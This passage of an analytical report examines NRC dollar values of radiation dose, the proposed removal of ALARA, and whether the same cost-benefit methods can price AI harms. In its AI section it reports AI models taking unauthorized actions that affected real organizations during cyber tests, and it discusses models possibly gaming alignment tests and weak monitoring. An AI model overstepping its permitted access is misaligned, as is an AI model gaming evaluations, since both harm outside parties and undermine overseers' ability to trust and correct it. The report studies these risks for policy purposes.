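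Von Hippel and Schoeppner used the NRC's frequencies to estimate the chance of a fire across all U.S. pools during the remaining licensed lives of the country's reactors. They got about 1 percent, with a range from 0.14 to 6 percent. A 1 percent chance of displacing 3.5 million people sounds much more serious than an expected benefit of $6.6 million per pool, even though both come from the NRC staff's work.

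The National Academies recommended a new risk assessment that would include sabotage. It would describe what could happen and give the probability and consequences of each event separately, as well as their product. The Academies also suggested reporting the area of contaminated land and the number of people who would have to move. The Peach Bottom study had given these figures for one plant before the commissioners voted. The staff supplied the averages for all the pools, including the $701 billion, only when the Academies asked for them, more than a year after the vote.

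## The dollar value as a replacement for "as low as reasonably achievable"

The decisions on filtered vents and spent fuel pools concerned accidents, but workers at nuclear facilities and people who live nearby also receive small doses from routine operations. Licensees must keep those doses as low as is reasonably achievable (ALARA), even when the doses are within the limits. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop that requirement and to let licensees use the $5,200 conversion factor to judge when they have reduced doses enough.

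The proposal carries out part of Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on May 23, 2025. The order calls for a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations and aims to raise American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. According to AIP, it directed the NRC to reconsider both ALARA and the linear no-threshold model, which it said led to "irrational results," such as requiring plants to protect against radiation below natural levels. The NRC decided to keep a linear model of cancer risk, so the main change is to ALARA.

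The NRC published the proposed rule on July 15 and set an August 31 deadline for comments, according to Greenberg Traurig's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026). The rule was still a proposal in late August, when Brumfiel reported on it in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026). In July, the NRC said it expected to finish the rule within months. The final version may differ from the proposal and would take effect 30 days after publication.

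### What the NRC thinks is wrong with ALARA

ALARA doesn't define when further efforts to reduce doses stop being reasonable. In its proposal, the NRC argues that licensees can't tell when they have done enough and that inspectors may enforce the requirement inconsistently. It believes the requirement has gradually become an expectation that plants use any available means of reducing dose, however small the reduction.

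The NRC was less critical of ALARA in 2021, when it denied the petitions against the linear no-threshold model. Commenters had complained that ALARA imposed excessive costs and held back the industry. The agency answered that a licensee complies by taking reasonable measures, not by reaching the lowest possible dose. It still considers that description correct, but now thinks practice has moved too far from it for a clarification to help.

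Its most concrete evidence is that plants differ widely in how much they will pay to avert a person-rem, and that their benchmarks generally "significantly exceed" the NRC's own value. The NRC gives no dollar figures for these benchmarks, so readers can't tell how large the excess is.

### Why plants pay more than $5,200

High spending to avert dose is weak evidence of overregulation, because averting dose also saves plants money on labor. One Department of Energy project valued a person-rem at $11,000 for this reason.

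Suppose a job will take 4 person-rem, and the only qualified welder on site can receive another 2 rem before reaching the yearly limit. The plant could bring in a second welder for $40,000 or install shielding that halves the dose. The shielding would avoid 2 person-rem and save the $40,000, so each person-rem avoided would be worth $20,000 to the plant before counting any benefit to health. The plant would pay for the shielding even if the NRC did not require ALARA.

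The conversion factor leaves these savings out, so a plant has a business reason for part of the gap between $5,200 and its own benchmark. A shortage of workers probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the NRC says that workers rarely receive more than a small fraction of the dose limits and that shortages arise mainly during maintenance. A plant that paid $50,000 per person-rem purely to protect health would be spending about $86 million for each expected cancer death it prevented, nearly seven times the NRC's current value of a statistical life. The NRC would have a much stronger case if it showed how often plants pay that much for health alone.

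### What the rule would change

The current rule requires licensees to use procedures and engineering controls to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA). Under the proposed rule, they would use those controls and a "graded approach to dose management" to keep doses within the limits. In a graded approach, protective measures increase as doses pass fixed thresholds.

| Expected dose in a year | Who receives it | What would apply |
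|---|---|---|
| 25 to 100 millirem | Public | A cost-benefit comparison, as one accepted method |
| More than 100 millirem | Public | NRC approval of a higher limit |
| More than 100 millirem | Workers | Training in radiation safety |
| More than 500 millirem | Workers | Monitoring of each worker's dose |
| More than 5 rem | Workers | An extension of the limit, authorized in advance |

The training and monitoring requirements already exist. They help a licensee know what doses people are receiving, but don't require it to reduce them.

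The ordinary limits would remain 5 rem a year for workers and 100 millirem for the public, but the proposal would make both easier to exceed. A licensee could let a worker receive up to 10 rem in one year if the worker's total over five years stayed within 25 rem. It would have to tell the worker the estimated dose and risk, and it could not use the exception for minors or women who had declared a pregnancy. The NRC has allowed a similar exception since 1991, but no licensee has used it, probably because of the paperwork. The NRC can already approve public limits of up to 500 millirem a year in some cases, and the proposal would remove that ceiling.

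The extension for workers could reduce spending on dose reduction even at plants where ALARA makes no difference. In the welding example, the first welder could now do the whole job, so installing the shielding would no longer save the plant $40,000. The only remaining benefit would be to health, worth $10,400 at $5,200 per person-rem.

States that have agreements with the NRC to license users of radioactive material would also have to remove ALARA. The NRC wants their version of the main requirement to be essentially identical to its own, so a state could not keep ALARA for its hospitals or laboratories.

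### How licensees would use the $5,200

The NRC plans to put the $5,200 figure in later guidance, not in the rule itself, as one example of a reasonable standard. If a protective measure cost more than that per person-rem averted, a licensee would have an accepted reason to leave it out and let people receive the dose, provided their doses stayed within the applicable limits.

Take shielding that would save 4 person-rem:

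4 × $5,200 = $20,800

A licensee could decline to install the shielding if it cost $25,000, because the dose it would avert is valued at only $20,800. But that value is in 2014 dollars. At the NRC's updated figure of $7,300, the same dose reduction is worth $29,200, which is more than the shielding would cost. The proposal labels the $5,200 as a 2014 figure but doesn't explain whether licensees would have to update it.

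The result also depends on how long the shielding lasts. If the plant could use it in five maintenance periods, two years apart, the total benefit would be about $81,000 at a 7 percent discount rate. An analyst who counted only the first period would reject shielding worth more than three times its cost. The guidance would need to settle such questions before the calculation could be as objective as the NRC hopes.

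Even so, a dollar value would improve on the word "reasonable." A licensee and an inspector might still disagree about the dose or the cost, but they would know what to estimate.

It is less clear whether a licensee would have to adopt measures that pass the test. Suppose the shielding cost only $5,000 and would reduce the yearly doses of four workers from 2 rem to 1 rem each. Its benefit would be four times its cost, and under ALARA the plant would have little excuse not to install it. But all four workers would already be within the 5-rem limit, and the NRC says it wants to require further reductions only where they are reasonable and "supportive of compliance with those dose limits." On a strict reading, the plant could leave the shielding out.

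A true replacement for ALARA would require measures that cost less than $5,200 per person-rem and excuse those that cost more. The proposal explicitly excuses the more expensive measures but does not explicitly require the cheaper ones. Guidance might add that requirement, but with the proposed rule the NRC issued no guidance on using the value for worker doses. The three draft guides it did issue cover medical institutions, releases from facilities that handle radioactive materials, and uranium recovery.

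The proposal would also add an option for a licensee that closes a site and wants to leave some contamination in place, with restrictions on how the site is used. The licensee could use a cost-benefit analysis to show that further cleanup is not worth its cost.

### Public doses and the 25-millirem threshold

For doses to the public, a licensee could make the comparison using the assumptions behind the conversion factor. It would not have to analyze projected doses below 25 millirem a year. The NRC considers this cutoff safe because licensees usually calculate the dose to a hypothetical person with the greatest possible exposure, so real people receive less.

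The threshold depends on the dose to an individual, while the conversion factor applies to everyone's dose added together. This can put the analysis in the wrong place:

- If 10 people each receive 30 millirem a year, the collective dose is 0.3 person-rem, worth $1,560. The licensee would have to manage this dose, but hardly any measure would be cheap enough to pass.
- If 100,000 people each receive 1 millirem a year, the collective dose is 100 person-rem, worth $520,000. The licensee would not have to analyze it.

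The second case is extreme. The EPA studied air emissions from 412 facilities and found that most gave nobody more than 1 millirem a year and none gave anyone more than 10. Average doses nearby would be lower, so the threshold probably excludes little of value at existing facilities. It could matter more for a new type of facility close to a large population.

The NRC's accident analyses count doses of a single millirem at full value, but the proposal would let licensees ignore them. If the evidence of harm from such doses is too weak to justify spending by licensees, the NRC should explain why it is strong enough to use in accident analyses.

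For most facilities other than power reactors, the NRC would also raise its constraint on air emissions from 10 to 25 millirem a year. A facility that exceeded the new level would have to consider corrective measures, and could again use $5,200 per person-rem to test whether they were worth the cost. If none were, it could propose a higher constraint below the public dose limit.

The NRC estimates that 70 years of exposure at the current 10-millirem constraint would add 3.5 in 10,000 to a person's lifetime risk of fatal cancer, compared with 8.7 in 10,000 at the new 25-millirem constraint. It considers both increases small compared with the ordinary risk of cancer. The change also depends on the EPA, which withdrew its own rules for these facilities in the 1990s partly because the NRC had adopted the 10-millirem constraint. The EPA would have to accept that 25 millirem still leaves the "ample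 margin of safety" that the Clean Air Act requires.

### What happens to the $1,000

Appendix I to 10 CFR Part 50, the rule on power reactors' routine releases, still contains the value of $1,000 per person-rem that the Commission wanted updated in 2022. The 2026 proposal would leave that value unchanged but let reactor operators avoid it.

A new Section VI of the appendix would give reactors an alternative objective of 25 millirem a year from all routine releases, with no dollar test for going lower. Plants could still choose the older approach, which has stricter objectives and the $1,000 test, so the only dollar value of dose in the NRC's regulations would become optional.

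If the NRC adopts the proposal unchanged, a plant using the older approach would value a person-rem at $1,000, a licensee following the new guidance might use $5,200, and the NRC's own analysts would use $7,300. A person-rem is supposed to represent the same expected harm in all three cases, so differences in risk can't explain the different values.

### The cost of any added dose

According to the draft regulatory analysis, the rule would save the industry $9.53 million a year at a 7 percent discount rate. The NRC would save $704,000 and state regulators $244,000, for a total of about $10.5 million. In its summary of the analysis, the NRC includes no cost for additional radiation dose and concludes only that exposures would remain within safe limits.

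In *EPN Comments on NRC Radiation Framework* (2026), the Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA staff, objects to this omission. It says the analysis treats increased exposure of workers and the public as a benefit but never calculates it, and argues that more exposure is a cost.

The network is right that extra dose has a negative value. A licensee may save money by allowing more dose, but under the NRC's own method, the analyst should subtract the dollar value of that dose from the savings. At $7,300 per person-rem, an increase of about 1,400 person-rem a year would cancel the whole $10.5 million. That would happen if 14,000 workers each received an extra 0.1 rem a year, which would be expected to cause about 0.8 cancer deaths.

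The increase could be much smaller, because licensees could keep their existing programs. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, told reporters that he did not expect major changes at today's large reactors, according to McDermott. But if plants keep protecting workers as they do now, they won't save money on protection, and most of the $9.53 million must come from elsewhere.

Reduced paperwork is one likely source of the savings. The NRC expects the rule to save about 37,000 hours of paperwork a year, mostly in industrial radiography, which uses radioactive sources to inspect welds and other parts. At an assumed $150 an hour, that would be worth $5.6 million, more than half of the industry's savings. The headline figure may therefore be a poor guide to whether removing ALARA is worthwhile. To find out, the NRC would have to estimate how much less licensees would spend on protection and how much more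 dose people would receive, then price that dose with its own conversion factor.

### Whether the limits are enough without ALARA

Nieh defended the proposal as "raising the standard for regulatory clarity, not lowering the standard for safety," according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026). He expects companies designing smaller reactors to benefit most, because they could plan around clearer requirements. The NRC also argues that unbalanced use of ALARA may discourage nuclear energy and so do more harm than the radiation. McDermott reported that the Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA.

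Idaho National Laboratory wanted the NRC to go further. In July 2025 it suggested raising the public dose limit, partly to make people more accepting of radiation. The NRC declined to propose a higher general limit but asked for comments on what level would be appropriate. McGuire of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which favors new reactors, wrote that the group supported keeping the linear no-threshold model but had concerns about other parts of the rule.

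The NRC's case depends on the dose limits being safe enough by themselves, which is doubtful for workers. The agency meant the 5-rem limit to keep their risk of death close to that in other industries. But at the risk coefficient in the conversion factor, a worker who received 5 rem in a year would have about a 1 in 345 chance of fatal cancer from that exposure. That is higher than the yearly death rate from accidents even in dangerous jobs such as logging. Cancer deaths come later and take fewer years of life, but the risk is still higher than in ordinary industries after accounting for this. The risks are similar only if most workers stay far below the limit.

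Doses do stay far below the limit, and the NRC gives much of the credit to practices founded on ALARA. It calls the resulting low risk a net benefit but suspects that plants paid too much for it. Low doses also made the limit itself less important. The International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends that workers average no more than 2 rem a year over five years, a recommendation the NRC declined to adopt in 1991. Under the proposed extension, a worker could receive 25 rem in five years, compared with 10 under the international recommendation.

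The NRC argues that the change is consistent with international safety standards, which require "optimization" of protection, because following its new rules would count as optimization. This is hard to accept, because the International Atomic Energy Agency defines optimization as finding the level of protection that makes doses as low as reasonably achievable, and the proposed rule aims only to keep doses within the limits.

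The NRC could still use the conversion factor. It could keep the duty to reduce doses below the limits and define a reasonable measure as one that costs less than the current value per person-rem averted, with labor savings counted separately. Licensees would then know when they could stop reducing doses, and workers would still get protection that was worth its cost. The NRC rejected only clarifying ALARA because it thought the change was unlikely to last, but a numerical test in the regulations would be much harder to ignore than a statement of intent.

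## Whether the same calculation can be run for AI harms

To judge an AI safeguard by a test like the NRC's, an analyst would need to estimate the same quantities as for a reactor accident. Analysts can roughly estimate most of these for crimes that AI makes easier, such as fraud and ransomware, but they have very little evidence on which to base estimates for the loss of human control over AI systems.

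| Link in the calculation | Reactor accident | AI-assisted cybercrime | Loss of control over AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Probabilistic risk assessment | Crime data and expert estimates | Judgments in words |
| Exposure | Person-rem | No common unit | No common unit |
| Harm | 5.8 fatal cancers per 10,000 person-rem | Damage per successful attack | Unknown |
| Price | $9.0 million per death | Mostly in dollars already | VSL for deaths, nothing accepted for the rest |
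| Effect of a safeguard | Same assessment with and without the measure | Missing, but analysts could add it | Disputed |

### No counterpart to the person-rem

No measure of AI use predicts harm the way the person-rem predicts cancers. A million people asking a chatbot for recipes create less danger than one criminal gang asking it for help with ransomware. Training compute, the number of calculations a developer performs to build a model, is no better a predictor, because it doesn't measure how many people the model puts at risk. California and New York both use a training compute cutoff of 10²⁶ operations in their AI safety laws, according to *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

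Measured rates of AI incidents vary widely with the set of runs examined. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found the first three cases by searching about 141,000 test transcripts, a rate of 1 in 47,000. After finding a fourth, it searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious, which makes the rate 1 in 120 million. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions that affected real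 people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 percent.

The highest of these rates is 25 million times the lowest, although each was counted correctly. The 43 runs were all attempts at a hacking challenge, with internet access and without the usual safeguards. Most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to break into anything. An analyst would have to show that the test conditions resembled ordinary use before multiplying any of these rates by a year's AI use.

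An analyst could price deaths from an AI incident without a unit of exposure by valuing them directly at the value of a statistical life (VSL), just as the NRC already counts property losses directly in dollars. But each AI hazard would need its own model of how the harm happens. The NRC can use the same conversion factor for a filter, a pump and a lead shield because every source of radiation shares one risk coefficient.

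### Models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

The most developed attempt covers crime and espionage by computer. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of attacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable hackers. Each model estimates a yearly loss in dollars:

expected loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

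Suppose 200 gangs each attempt 50 attacks a year, 2 percent succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected loss is $100 million a year. If AI lets each gang make 75 attempts and raises the success rate to 3 percent, the loss becomes $225 million, so AI adds $125 million. (These numbers are invented.)

Estimating the chance of success takes more work. To succeed, an attacker must complete several steps, such as getting into a network and then moving between its computers. As in a reactor PRA, the analyst multiplies the probabilities of each step, given that the previous one succeeded, so small changes compound. If AI raises the chance of completing each step of a five-step attack from 60 to 70 percent, the chance of completing all five more than doubles, from about 8 to 17 percent.

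Murray and colleagues used crime reports, past cases and expert review to assess the situation without AI. This evidence is patchy, because attackers don't publish their failures and victims often hide attacks to protect their reputations. The researchers had no direct evidence of AI's effect, so they asked experts to infer it from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. The experts judged, for example, how much more often a gang would succeed with a model that could solve a particular hacking problem.

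The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part in a Delphi study, in which they gave estimates, discussed them in a workshop and then revised them. This took so much work that the nine covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. For the other scenarios, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts, and one human specialist checked the answers for implausible values.

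In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected loss was higher with the AI available in late 2025 than without AI. It was lower in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But part of it came from the estimating method, because the simulated experts had replaced a wide range of possible losses with a narrower one, which removed some of the very large losses and lowered the average.

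Comparing the human and simulated experts in the scenario that used both gives some idea of the uncertainty. The two groups mostly agreed on probabilities, differing by 6 percent on average. They disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers, where the simulated estimates were up to 70 percent lower. When the estimates are multiplied together, the two groups' results for how much AI increases the total loss could differ by more than a factor of ten. One human expert also estimated that the number of attackers with AI would be only a third of the starting value without it, apparently because they overlooked that value.

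The average loss in the human experts' results was also higher than three-quarters of the simulated outcomes, so a few very bad outcomes accounted for much of it. Experts find such outcomes the hardest to estimate, and the models don't treat them separately. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and consider them more suitable for comparing risks. Their assumptions about current AI are also out of date. They assume a model that could solve 55 percent of the problems in one benchmark and 12.5 percent in the other, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

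The models don't estimate how much a safeguard would help, which is the most important quantity for a cost-benefit analysis. They assume that attackers can use AI without restriction, because determined attackers could get around the safeguards of the time. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets access. In the example above, a safeguard that kept AI away from 40 percent of the gangs would be worth $50 million a year, or nothing if the gangs could switch to another company's model. The models also leave out improvements in victims' defenses, which would reduce the losses.

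Murray and colleagues describe the general method in a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) borrows more directly from nuclear practice. Under its framework, assessors search systematically for hazards, trace each one forward to its consequences and backward to its causes, and record their reasoning in a workbook. This process can keep an analyst from overlooking a path to harm, but it can't supply failure rates, which reactor analysts get partly from decades of records on pumps and valves.

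### How developers and reviewers judge misalignment

An AI system is misaligned if it acts on goals that its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses whether misalignment in the company's models could cause a catastrophe. Part of its argument is structured like a PRA, considering first how likely a dangerous kind of misalignment is and then how likely the company's defenses are to prevent the harm. But it gives its conclusions in words rather than numbers. It describes severe misalignment that affects a model's behavior everywhere, without the company knowing, as "very unlikely," and the defenses as "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed.

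Suppose "very unlikely" means 1 in 100 and "somewhat likely" means 60 percent. The chance of misalignment that gets past the defenses is then 1 in 250. If "very unlikely" means 1 in 10,000, the chance is 1 in 25,000. Both are reasonable readings of the words, but they could lead to opposite decisions about an expensive safeguard. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company raised its rating for this risk from "very low" to "low," but a reader can't tell from those words whether the risk rose by half or tenfold.

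METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument about misalignment risk in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July. Their main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited, not that Anthropic's training or safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

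If the risk is low because capabilities are limited, an estimate for one model may be badly wrong for the next. The review also gives little help in valuing safeguards, because a safeguard's benefit is the risk it removes, not the risk that remains. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove passages but made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions in response to the company's comments.

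METR has also reviewed Anthropic's claims about whether its models could automate research and development. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but did not think Anthropic's evidence established this. An internal survey on how people used the model had too small a sample, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR based its agreement on evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the July models also posed a low catastrophic risk but might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

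Anthropic and METR agreed that these risks were low or very low but disagreed about the evidence. If both had estimated the risks numerically, readers could see how much their estimates differed.

### Which harms have a price

Fraud, ransomware and computer outages are the easiest AI harms to price, because much of the loss is money and businesses keep records of what they lose. Cybercrime costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but it is hard to work out how much of that AI causes. If the total were $300 billion, each percentage point due to AI would be worth $3 billion, so an error of a few points would change the estimate by more than most safeguards cost.

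An attack that killed thousands of people, for example with a biological weapon that AI helped to design, would be almost as simple to price. The VSL applies to a small risk of dying in such an attack just as it does to a small risk of radiation-induced cancer, although people might pay more to avoid one than the other. But the frequency of such attacks is very uncertain. Ransomware attacks are common enough for analysts to learn from last year's losses, but there is no comparable record of AI-assisted mass killings. Analysts would have to rely on experts to estimate how many people are willing to attempt one, how much AI would help them, and how likely they would be to succeed.

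Loss of human control is harder still to price, even short of extinction. If AI systems stopped following human instructions, some of the consequences might be deaths and lost production, which can be priced. But people would also lose the ability to decide how their society is run, and studies of wages or smoke detectors can't measure what that ability is worth to them. The erosion of institutions is hard to price for the same reason. If convincing fabricated evidence made people stop trusting courts or elections, an economist might estimate the cost of extra security or longer trials, but that estimate would leave out most of the harm.

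The NRC doesn't put a dollar value on the loss of communities after a large radiation release, but its analysts could estimate how many people would have to leave. To estimate AI's damage to institutions, analysts would first have to agree on what to count.

### Why a legal definition of catastrophe isn't a price

Two American states already define an AI catastrophe with numerical thresholds. California's SB 53 covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model (one of the most powerful models) will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of several listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025).

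New York's RAISE Act originally set its threshold for harm at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Governor Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It now uses the California law's definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

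The thresholds in these laws can't be used to derive the dollar value of a life. Dividing $1 billion by 50 people gives $20 million per person, but an earlier version of SB 53 used 100 people and the same $1 billion, according to a California State Assembly analysis, which would have given $10 million. Lawmakers could halve the number of people without any change in what the public would pay to avoid a risk of death. The count also includes serious injuries, and avoiding an injury is worth less than avoiding a death in any cost-benefit analysis.

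A threshold determines which events the law covers but, unlike a conversion factor, doesn't measure how bad each one is. The definition puts 51 serious injuries in the same category as a million deaths. An incident that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would fall below both thresholds, although at $9 million per death the total loss would be $1.26 billion. Each of two hundred incidents that killed 10 people would also fall below the threshold, although together the deaths alone would be valued at $18 billion.

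The definition also gives no probability beyond the words "foreseeable and material." An analyst could still use it to estimate the yearly chance that AI causes an incident above its threshold. Murray and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds some amount, because they can learn little about the worst cases from an average.

### A break-even case

An analyst who doesn't know the probability can use break-even analysis, as with filtered vents. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million a year and might prevent an AI-assisted attack that would kill 10,000 people:

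- 10,000 × $9 million = $90 billion
- $100 million / $90 billion = 1/900

The safeguard is worth its cost if it lowers the yearly probability of the attack by at least 1 in 900. At the NRC's updated VSL of $12.6 million, a reduction of 1 in 1,260 would be enough.

This is a legitimate use of the VSL, because the risk to each person is small. If the attack could strike anyone in a country of 340 million, the safeguard would lower each person's yearly risk of death by about 1 in 31 million. The calculation assumes that people would pay an average of 29 cents a year for that reduction, which doesn't seem excessive.

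The 1 in 900 is the reduction in probability, not the probability itself, so a weak safeguard is worth its cost only if the initial risk is higher.

| Share of the risk the safeguard removes | Yearly probability of the attack at which it breaks even |
|---|---|
| All | 1 in 900 |
| Half | 1 in 450 |
| 10 percent | 1 in 90 |
| 1 percent | 1 in 9 |

An official who thinks the yearly probability is 1 in 10,000 can reject this safeguard without knowing how well it works, since even eliminating the risk would be worth only $9 million a year. An official who thinks the probability is 1 in 100 should want the safeguard if it removes at least 11 percent of the risk. The calculation also limits total spending. At a probability of 1 in 450, eliminating the risk is worth $200 million a year, so buying two safeguards at this price would be worthwhile only if together they removed all of the risk.

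The size of the event matters as much as its probability. California would count an attack that killed 51 people as a catastrophe, but preventing those deaths would be worth only $459 million. To justify its cost, the same safeguard would then have to lower the yearly probability of the attack by about 22 percentage points.

The calculation doesn't show whether the reduction is 1 in 900, and experience won't show it soon either. Even if the probability of an attack were 1 in 450 a year, there would be a 98 percent chance of no attack in a decade. If experts' estimates of the reduction ranged from 1 in 9,000 to 1 in 90, the safeguard's estimated value would range from $10 million to $1 billion a year.

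The cost may also be uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. The cost of a delay includes whatever good the delayed model would have done in the meantime, which might be worth much more than the company's own expense. But the $90 billion covers only deaths, so counting injuries and economic damage would make the safeguard easier to justify.

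### Whether estimates would improve decisions

A company that turns down a safeguard implicitly puts a value on the risk, even if it never calculates one. Murray and colleagues argue that published numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree. The NRC's experience supports this, since critics of its spent fuel analysis could trace the result to particular assumptions.

Nuclear estimates aren't always much more precise than estimates of AI harms. For some spent fuel pools, the NRC staff's highest benefit estimate was about 700 times the lowest. The tenfold disagreement about cyberattacks is smaller, but it concerns only one scenario, and nuclear analysts have tested many of the parts in their models.

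The strongest objection is that estimates of AI harm may not improve with effort as nuclear ones do. A reactor stays much the same for decades, so its owner can keep correcting the PRA, whereas AI developers replace their models every few months. A reactor also doesn't behave differently because someone is testing it, but Cotra, who works at METR, writes that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game alignment tests. She also thinks nobody can confidently put a limit on the risk of losing control, even over a period of months, because AI might suddenly start improving itself much faster.

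The company that makes the model holds most of the evidence and has a financial interest in a low estimate of the risk. When plausible estimates range from 1 in 250 to 1 in 25,000, it can choose one that makes almost any safeguard look too expensive. People might then trust a precise figure more than the word "low", even though the evidence behind it is no better.

The case for estimating losses from cybercrime is stronger than the case against, because losses happen every year and analysts can use them to check and correct their forecasts. For loss of control, a single estimate would currently depend more on who made it than on the risk. Break-even analysis is still worth doing for the deaths such an event might cause, because a regulator could ask a company that rejects a safeguard why it thinks the safeguard would reduce the risk by less than the break-even amount. The company would have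 to answer with evidence. Cotra argues that the field most lacks evidence about how companies manage the risk, published in enough detail for outside scientists to judge.

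## Putting a price on catastrophe

As the NRC acknowledges, the value of a statistical life (VSL) applies only to small reductions in risk, but a catastrophe could expose everyone to a large risk at once. If everyone in the country faced a 1 percent risk of death, removing it would be worth $90,000 per person at the NRC's VSL of $9 million. That is more than the country's yearly output per person, about $85,000.

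### Large risks and limited incomes

The VSL breaks down at large risks because people pay for safety with money they also need for other things. Giving up 1 percent of a year's spending might mean a cheaper holiday, but giving up 60 percent might mean losing a home. Economists represent this with a utility function, a formula for how well off people are at each level of consumption. Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses one in which halving a person's consumption makes each dollar worth four times as much to them. He sets the VSL at $10 million, about 180 times what the average American consumes in a year.

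The table is a new calculation from those two assumptions. It shows the largest share of one year's consumption a person would pay if the whole payment had to come out of that year.

| Risk of death removed | If the VSL stayed constant | Allowing for limited income |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.8 percent | 1.8 percent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 18 percent | 15 percent |
| 1 in 100 | 180 percent | 64 percent |
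| 1 in 10 | 1,800 percent | 95 percent |

The columns match at 1 in 10,000 and are fairly close at 1 in 1,000. At 1 in 100, the constant VSL gives a figure almost three times too high. People could pay more by borrowing or spreading the cost over many years, but their payments could not keep rising in proportion to the risk.

### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

Jones uses this utility function to ask how much a country should spend to keep AI from killing everyone. In his model, the danger comes once, at the end of a period of about ten years. Until then, people divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk. The best share to spend, *s*, satisfies:

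s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

- η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent.
- δ is the risk of extinction.
- V is the value of a person's remaining life, in years of consumption.

With values that Jones considers low, the right side is 0.01 × 1 percent × 180, or 1.8 percent. His full model starts from a 1 percent risk, which spending can lower to no less than 0.5 percent. Spending an entire year's GDP would lower it to 0.75 percent. On these assumptions, he finds that the country should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent. For the United States, that is about $4.6 trillion a year.

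This result is hard to reconcile with the assumptions behind it. Spending a year's GDP would cost about $85,000 per person and lower the risk of extinction by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth only $25,000 per person. The March 2025 version of the model seems to include ten years of spending when calculating the reduction in risk, but only one year of lost consumption when calculating the cost. The last column of the table shows the best level of spending recalculated with all ten years of cost included.

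| Assumptions | Jones's result, share of GDP per year | With ten years of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 percent | 0 |
| Initial risk of 0.5 percent | 8.3 percent | 0 |
| Initial risk of 2 percent | 23.2 percent | 0 |
| Only a fifth of the risk removable | 5.9 percent | 0 |
| VSL of $5 million | 8.3 percent | 0 |
| One future generation also counted | 29.5 percent | 4.9 percent |

With the full cost included, the first dollar of spending at the baseline buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety. Spending becomes worthwhile once the initial risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. At 5 percent, the best amount to spend is 8.3 percent of GDP a year, and at 10 percent it is 15.8 percent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was also 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. His case for very large spending therefore holds if one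 accepts those estimates, but not at the 1 percent he chose to be conservative.

Jones also ran the model with 10 million random combinations of assumptions. The results averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, and a third of them were zero. Including the full cost would change both figures.

Halving the VSL has the same effect as halving the initial risk, because the model multiplies the two. But agencies' VSLs differ by much less than estimates of AI risk do, and the effectiveness of spending is even more uncertain. Jones lets the share of removable risk eliminated by spending a year's GDP range from zero to 99 percent, and he does not base that range on evidence about any particular safeguard.

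He finds support in the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP facing a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. As he acknowledges, this doesn't show that 4 percent was the right amount. People who stayed home were protecting themselves from an illness that was already spreading, so their behavior may be a poor guide to what they would pay to reduce a disputed future risk.

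### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

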